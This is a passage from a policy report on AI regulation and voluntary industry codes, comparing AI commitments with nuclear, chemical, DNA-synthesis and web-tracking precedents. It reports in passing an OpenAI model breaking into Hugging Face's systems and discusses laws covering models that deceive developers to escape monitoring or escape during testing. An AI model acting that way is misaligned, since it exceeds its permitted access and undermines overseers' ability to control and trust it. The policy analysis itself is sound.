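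OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the full code, so having both a code and a law did not prevent the break-ins. But the break-ins happened before the Commission could fine anyone, which makes them a poor test of whether enforcement works.

The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

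### State laws in the United States

No federal law places similar duties on American developers, but California and New York have passed their own.

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar et al., 2025) recommended more disclosure, outside assessment of models and protection for whistleblowers. After the controversy over SB 1047, state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

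Newsom signed one of these bills, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe how they take account of national and international standards, so the law could require them to address a future NIST test without requiring them to use it.

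A developer can still weaken its framework under SB 53, but it has to publish any significant change within 30 days and give its reasons, so it is harder to withdraw a promise quietly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. A developer that expected to earn more than the fine from an early release might accept the penalty, although the publicity could cost it more.

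New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53.

Neither state's definition of such an incident fits the Hugging Face case well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the two laws with a federal draft and found that the states generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, unless a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting or deceiving anyone might not count. The federal draft did not require actual harm, but it did not cover models that deceive their developers.

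California may soon go much further. State lawmakers introduced bills on 7 December 2026 that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, create safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

Other states reward companies for using NIST's work. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans a short list of practices, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or crime. A company that discovers a violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law included a comparable defence, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

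This gives companies a real incentive to adopt NIST's guidance at almost no cost to the state. But because the Profile lets each company set its own thresholds, careless companies could claim the defence as well as careful ones.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals before Congress on 4 December 2026. None is law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

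| Proposal | Status | Who would test models | How it would control them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No advanced model can be released without approval |
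| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the problems that voluntary codes leave unsolved. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The act would also let NIST's testing unit limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought these powers would in effect let the unit ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would also avoid most of the antitrust risk that companies would face if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

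The Act's main drawback is delay. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to halt a model by emergency order almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. Developers release several generations of models in 18 months, so even supporters of binding law need something in place until then.

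The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to keep a coalition together. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of the loss of state laws.

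The July bill was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Trahan has said they are still talking.

All of these proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which should help because most of the sponsors are Democrats. The proposals would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

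### Liability as an alternative

A legislature could instead make developers pay for the damage their models cause and let them decide how to prevent it. The government would not have to choose the right cyberattack test, and developers would be liable even if they refused to sign a voluntary code.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 1,000, and a test that costs 4 would cut the chance to 0.5%. The test reduces the expected damage by 5, so a developer that expects to pay for all the damage will run it. But if the developer expects to win half of the lawsuits, the test saves it only 2.5, and it has no financial reason to run it. The same is true if it would go bankrupt after paying 500. Liability therefore works least well for the largest disasters, which may cost more than any developer could pay.

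Victims also have trouble proving their cases, especially when a criminal used the model. The SAFE AI Act would help some of them, such as a company in Hugging Face's position, by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using protection from liability to attract developers to a voluntary scheme. Private bodies under government supervision would certify developers that opted in, and certified developers could not be sued over their customers' misuse of a model. In the example, protection from a 1% chance of paying 1,000 would be worth 10 to a developer, more than the cost of the test.

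But victims would give up their claims in exchange for the developer's certificate, so they would be worse off if certification meant little. In its comments on OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology took the opposite view to Ball's. It argued that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also noted that OpenAI had stated this principle without turning it into a workable legal standard. Ball's exchange makes sense only if the certifier is demanding and independent. A legislature could reduce the risk to victims by protecting certified developers from small claims but not from catastrophic ones.

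### Do codes prepare law or postpone it?

The published safety framework is the best example of a voluntary practice that became law. Anthropic developed its Responsible Scaling Policy with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and released it in 2023. The policy described tests for dangerous abilities and what the company would do if it found them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess their models' risks and set thresholds for severe ones, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* reported. They also agreed to publish their own frameworks. In 2025, the EU code required its signatories to give such a framework to a regulator, and later that year California's SB 53 made publishing one a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* described an emerging consensus on this way of regulating frontier models.

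The practice went from one company's policy to a state law in about two years. The voluntary stage probably made the law easier to pass, because the largest developers had already written frameworks and could hardly argue that the duty was impossible to meet. Legislators could also read real examples before deciding what to require.

But the order of events doesn't prove that the codes were necessary. California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and the bill already required developers to write a safety protocol. Legislators may have borrowed the idea from company policies, but they didn't need an international code to get it. The part of SB 1047 that companies had not already adopted, its stronger liability, did not become law. SB 53 lets developers choose their own limits, as they did in 2023. Any help that voluntary codes gave legislators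 was therefore limited to duties that companies had already accepted.

The evidence that voluntary promises delay legislation comes largely from statements by politicians and companies. Axios reported in 2023 that both parties had learned from recent history that promises of self-regulation "lead to bills dying", citing online privacy and digital political advertising. Lawmakers would propose a bill, and technology companies would quickly offer a new promise. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, an article about the White House commitments, presented this effect as a possible benefit, because guidelines that companies followed in good faith could ease the pressure for top-down control.

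OMFIF (2023), a think tank on finance and economic policy, published a similar criticism of responsible scaling policies. It said they expressed a belief that companies should be free to keep racing as long as they promised to run tests. In 2026, David Sacks also argued for a film-style ratings body as a way to head off government intervention. After the White House accord that September, Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

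These statements are good evidence that some people want voluntary action to replace law, but weaker evidence that it does so. Axios also blamed the failure of social media bills on party disputes, intense lobbying and a lack of interest among congressional leaders, any of which could have stopped the bills even if companies had promised nothing. A bill that had enough votes to pass and then lost them after companies signed a code would be stronger evidence, but none of the AI bills clearly fits that description.

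Members of Congress wrote tougher bills after the accord, which also suggests that it did not simply postpone legislation. On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to strengthen federal standards and independent testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The SAFE and MONITOR proposals both appeared after the accord and are stronger than the bill that came before it. The accord could still give some members a reason to vote against such bills.

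Legislators can make postponement less likely by setting a date. The EU set the date when developers' duties would begin and left the experts to write the code in the meantime. Congress could use the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act the same way. NIST's consortium would have until the deadline to agree on a cyberattack test with the developers, and a developer that obstructed the work would know the government could set the test without its agreement.

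## Did industry codes change conduct in other industries?

Other industries adopted voluntary codes long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. Participation has varied widely, from every American nuclear operator joining an inspection system to advertisers largely ignoring a privacy signal.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities fund INPO, a non-profit, and their chief executives hold most of its board seats. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also licenses and inspects the plants, so INPO's work supplements regulation.

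The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. INPO paid its own staff about as much as the industry did, so it had less trouble than a government agency hiring people who understood reactors.

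INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5 and kept the grades from the public. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer for damage at the plants, could read the grades at INPO's office, and it charged well-graded sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which none had ever tried to do.

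INPO established its authority at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more letters and scheduled more inspections. INPO's concerns led the regulator, the NRC, to order a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting the plant, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

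In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and called the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The utilities were hostages because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against the best one. According to King and Lenox, Rees also gave much of the credit to the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

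### How much of the improvement was INPO's work

American nuclear plants became much safer after INPO began its work. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission figures, workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level, and unplanned shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1985 and 2007. These shutdowns usually begin with an emergency stop, which strains equipment and makes a serious accident more likely.

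But the NRC also changed after Three Mile Island. In *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, Rust and Rothwell (1995) treated the accident as the cause of a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of federal safety regulation. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied the change in unplanned outages and assessed safety efforts led by the NRC. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

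Researchers usually separate such causes by comparing a programme's members with non-members, but they can't do that here because every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But the Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

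Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could change a company's behavior. Nobody knows how much of the tenfold fall in shutdowns would have happened without INPO.

Whether new reactor companies join INPO may help show if utilities joined because it was useful or because they had little choice. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. That reasoning is risky if the new companies do not join INPO, which helped to build that culture.

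Regulation may still bring some new companies into INPO. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, reported that many new companies will have to meet a federal rule on staff training. Utilities meet it through an accreditation process that INPO runs and the NRC reviews every year.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984, a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

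In 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to accept its ten principles and six codes, which covered matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for this when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

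King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took each facility's emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database that plants must report to, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They calculated what a facility of that size and type would normally emit and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level.

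Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than similar companies that did not join, and they improved more slowly afterwards. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during the period, so this second analysis relied on few cases. The results are better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

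The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could have credited Responsible Care with a large and real reduction in its pollution. The comparison with non-members counts against that claim. AI developers could make the same mistake if they credited a pledge with improvements that companies outside it were also making.

A harder problem is that companies choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution are keener to join, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for factors that would affect a company's decision to join but not pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join, but would not directly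 reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

They applied this method to 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

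The exact figure is less certain than it looks, partly because the method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution at its others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a slightly smaller sample. It found no average change in most of its analyses and a rise of 7–9% in the intensity of air pollution in a few. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

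Membership did reduce accidents, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They found that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller effect would save $180 million a year.

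The difference is most likely due to who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people nearby. A company therefore has a strong reason to use other members' advice on preventing explosions, but much less reason to spend money reducing emissions that the law already allows.

### What outside certification added

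Critics of Responsible Care had long wanted somebody other than the companies to check compliance. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) notes that the peer reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations.

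In 2002, the association approved certification by independent outsiders, and it made certification compulsory from 2005. Members had to get their first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

Third-party certification should have kept more companies from adopting the code only on paper, but two studies could not distinguish its effect on emissions or accidents from zero. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at member and non-member plants before and after certification was introduced, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities.

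Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. But the certifiers checked only whether a company had the required management system, and a company can follow such a system without reducing its pollution. Google's proposed audits of AI developers would begin with a similar check of whether each developer had followed its own framework. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, judged how well each plant was running.

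### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them over the internet, then post it to the customer. Most customers are researchers, but someone could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022).

Five companies responded in 2009 by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They said they together had 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). Under their Harmonized Screening Protocol, a member compares the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and checks who the customer is. The companies had consulted the FBI and other agencies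 for more than three years. The US government published its own voluntary guidance in 2010.

The consortium had 23 members by 2022. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards. A member could let its screening decline for years without the consortium finding out.

Estimates of the members' share of the industry vary with what is counted. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts it at roughly 80% of the industry, while AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that members account for a majority of the world's capacity.

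Even if members make 80% of all synthetic DNA, their screening won't stop a terrorist who knows which companies don't screen, because the terrorist will order from one of those. If the members' screening stops 95% of the dangerous orders they receive, it would stop 76% of all dangerous orders if those were spread evenly across the industry. Screening still helps against people who don't know which companies to use, and it leaves the police with fewer companies to watch.

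Non-members can also charge less than members, because members have to pay experts to examine suspicious orders. AEI argued for uniform screening standards, which would remove that advantage. In February 2026, more than 16 years after the consortium began, screening was still voluntary for American companies.

Nobody has a good measure of what the protocol has achieved. The absence of an attack with synthetic DNA is weak evidence that it works, since such attacks would be rare anyway. The founders said they already had strong security practices in 2009, so the protocol may partly have formalized what they were doing. Even the accuracy of screening is hard to judge, because experts disagree about which sequences are dangerous. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how a consortium working group had four developers of screening tools examine sequences from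 three groups of controlled organisms. The group wanted to establish a first common baseline, which the consortium had lacked when it adopted its protocol.

### Do Not Track

Companies that place adverts on a web page can often record each visit and combine it with the same person's visits to other sites. Do Not Track was meant to let people refuse this with a single browser setting. When the setting was on, the browser added a short signal to every request for a page. Each website and advertiser decided whether to respect the signal, which did not itself block anything.

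Firefox introduced the Do Not Track setting in January 2011, and Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers within a few months. That September the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, set up a working group of industry representatives and privacy advocates. Like NIST, W3C could bring the parties together but could not require anyone to adopt the resulting standard.

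The group had to define both the signal and how websites should respond to it. Defining the signal was fairly easy and was largely finished by 2013, but members disagreed about the response. A website might, for instance, stop showing targeted adverts but keep collecting the data behind them. Advertisers could say this complied with the signal, while privacy groups could say it was still tracking. After two years without agreement, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the advertising industry, left the group. Several privacy advocates had already left, according to Softpedia's *Do Not Track Is Dead as Ad Industry Group Quits Talk*.

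Advertisers had little to gain from a deal. Suppose an advert earns a website 3 if it can use tracking data and 1 if it can't. A site that respects the signal loses 2 per advert, while a rival that ignores it loses nothing. Visitors can't see which sites respect the signal, so those that do don't earn a better reputation. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) adds that many publishers, including news outlets, depended on advertising and could not easily have survived a complete ban on tracking.

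In 2012, Microsoft decided to turn on the Do Not Track signal by default in a new version of Internet Explorer. Advertisers reasonably objected that a default setting did not express the user's own choice. But they also stood to lose far more money if every user of a popular browser sent the signal than if only a few people turned it on themselves.

By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, as W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) records. Browser makers had done less to support a companion tool that would have let websites ask users for an exception. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* blamed them for this, and blamed publishers and advertisers for refusing to respect the signal.

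W3C closed the working group in January 2019. The group explained in *Tracking Compliance and Scope* that too few companies had adopted its rules and that there was no widespread sign that others planned to. Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. By then the setting could even make its users easier to track, because trackers could use it to help recognise a particular browser.

California later gave legal force to a similar signal, called Global Privacy Control. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle state claims, including that it had ignored the signal. The technology had changed little since 2011, but companies could now be penalized for ignoring the signal.

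### Comparing the four

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | DNA synthesis | Do Not Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities in 2010, all members | 160 members in 1996, out of about 1,500 firms | 5 members in 2009, 23 in 2022 | Very many websites and advertisers |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong after Bhopal | Probably strong after an attack, untested so far | Weak |
| Inspection | Every two years, by INPO and other utilities | Self-assessment, then outside certification from 2005 | A test on joining | None |
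| Sanctions | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | Expulsion, unused in the programme's first decade | Few beyond refusing entry | None |
| Threat of law | A regulator that can close a plant | Existing pollution and safety law, with more possible | Voluntary federal guidance | Weak in the US |
| Measured result | Much safer plants, but INPO's share is unknown | Fewer accidents, no less pollution | No good measure | Advertisers largely ignored it |

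In theory, companies comply with a voluntary code when there are few of them, when one company's failure hurts the rest, and when someone checks their work and can punish them. The nuclear industry met all of these conditions and Do Not Track met almost none, so their results fit the theory. After comparing Responsible Care with INPO, King and Lenox similarly suggested that a code needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the outcome.

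Four cases can't show which of these features matters most. INPO might have succeeded because it had only 26 members or because the NRC backed it, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. The cases are also well known partly because their outcomes were striking, so a random sample of industry codes might show a weaker pattern. The results are also hard to compare because reactor safety and compliance with a browser setting aren't measured on the same scale.

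One failure that the National Commission described was a voluntary programme, set up by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004, under which large investment banks assessed their own risks. Only a handful of banks took part, yet the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". This suggests that having a small number of firms is not enough to make a voluntary programme work.

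The other failure involved electric utilities, which had a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash. Federal regulators held back, and in 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO. The same organisation therefore took part in a strong scheme for one hazard and a weak one for another. This suggests that the scheme matters as well as the company's character. But the commission chose both examples to argue that self-policing can't replace government, so they are not a neutral sample either.

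The most informative comparison may be the one within Responsible Care. Accidents fell but pollution did not, even though the members, the codes and the lack of penalties were the same for both. Differences between industries can't easily explain that contrast. One difference was that the companies themselves stood to gain more from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution.

### Which features AI developers share

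Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and to some extent they share a reputation. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the heads of several rival companies discussed slowing the whole industry down.

King and Lenox noted that regulation limited economic competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival might see an unreleased model. Oil companies raised a similar concern when the National Commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, and the head of the federal drilling regulator warned that inspections might expose confidential technology. Offshore drilling also changes more than nuclear power does, and AI models change faster than oil rigs. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's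 chief executive, pointed out that his industry kept moving to new places and new methods, whereas nuclear plants stayed put and used a small number of designs.

AI developers could create a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) despite their rivalry. Nuclear utilities founded INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, although officials recalled that each had previously behaved like an "island unto itself". But a federal regulator could already close the utilities' plants, and an insurer soon had reason to care about the grades INPO gave them. American AI developers have no such regulator or insurer.

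Judging by Responsible Care, developers will probably adopt practices that protect their own products and staff more readily than those that protect strangers. A developer has good reason to learn from its rivals how to prevent the theft of its models, but it gains much less from testing whether those models help criminals attack a hospital.

That test also shares a weakness with DNA screening. If nine of ten developers refuse to help with cyberattacks, a criminal can use the tenth, provided its model is good enough. By contrast, a developer can prevent its own models from escaping during testing whatever its rivals do. A voluntary code with incomplete membership can therefore do more to prevent laboratory accidents than deliberate misuse, because everyone's safety from misuse may depend on the least careful developer with a capable model.

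## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI developers made their first joint safety promises to a government in July 2023 and a second set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers have tracked both. Several developers published safety policies to keep the Seoul promises and have since rewritten those policies.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, when the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

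The text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises:

- attack their own models to find dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and bring in outside experts to do the same
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
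- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

In the second promise, companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could develop and adopt shared standards, and the text gives NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an example. Read literally, this commits a company to take part in such a forum but not to adopt any standard.

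Another clause keeps the promises in effect until regulations on the same issues replace them. President Trump did not cancel the promises when he revoked Biden's AI order. The text does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has already replaced some of its promises, and nobody has the job of deciding whether it is right.

The promises also didn't cover every model. The July 2023 promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best, so it didn't cover a cheaper, weaker model, however many people used it.

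Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not promised to act on their test results in any particular way. A developer could run the cyberattack test, find that its model tripled a novice's success rate, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for answers only in what the company had published by the end of 2024, not in leaks, news reports or outside analysis. Two researchers scored every question separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

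The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for shared standards | 16 |
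| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Have its own staff attack its models | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Test for every danger on the White House list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Under the clause on shared standards, all 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to NIST's consortium, but none of the 30 questions covered whether a company had adopted a standard from it. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing such information because of their separate testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

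The promise to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%. Half of the companies made no such models and got much of the credit automatically, but the other eight averaged 84%. Many of those eight followed a published standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and six of them sat on its steering committee. This is the study's best example of companies adopting a standard, and it fits the argument that they adopt standards they helped to write. The promise also required companies to label a product rather than limit what it could do.

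The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score. The study reports it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. Both figures are low for a promise that was also in each company's interest, since a stolen model is a commercial loss.

### What the scores can't measure

A low score for security may only mean that a company published little about it, and a company with excellent security would get zero if it published nothing. Developers have good reasons not to disclose details of their defences that could help thieves, and only one of the eight promises was mainly about publishing information. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, but noted that at least one company had given public evidence on each of the security questions.

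The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The two scorers worked from the same documents but initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, partly because the promises were so vaguely worded. Regulators and customers will also struggle to judge whether a company has kept such promises.

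A high score doesn't show that signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored much higher than the rest, but they were the largest and best-resourced developers. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did before July 2023 and, ideally, compare the signatories with similar companies that never signed.

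### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required a specific document by a set date. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced 16 signatories on 21 May. Nine had already signed the White House text: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

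Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

This promise went further than the White House text by tying a decision to a test result. For the cyberattack test, a developer would have to set a limit on hacking ability and hold back any model that reached it without adequate safeguards, though it could set that limit very high. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies could also change their approach later if they published their reasons.

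Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. The Carnegie Endowment considered this a substantial limitation. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed just before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. That made 20 signatories.

### Who published a framework

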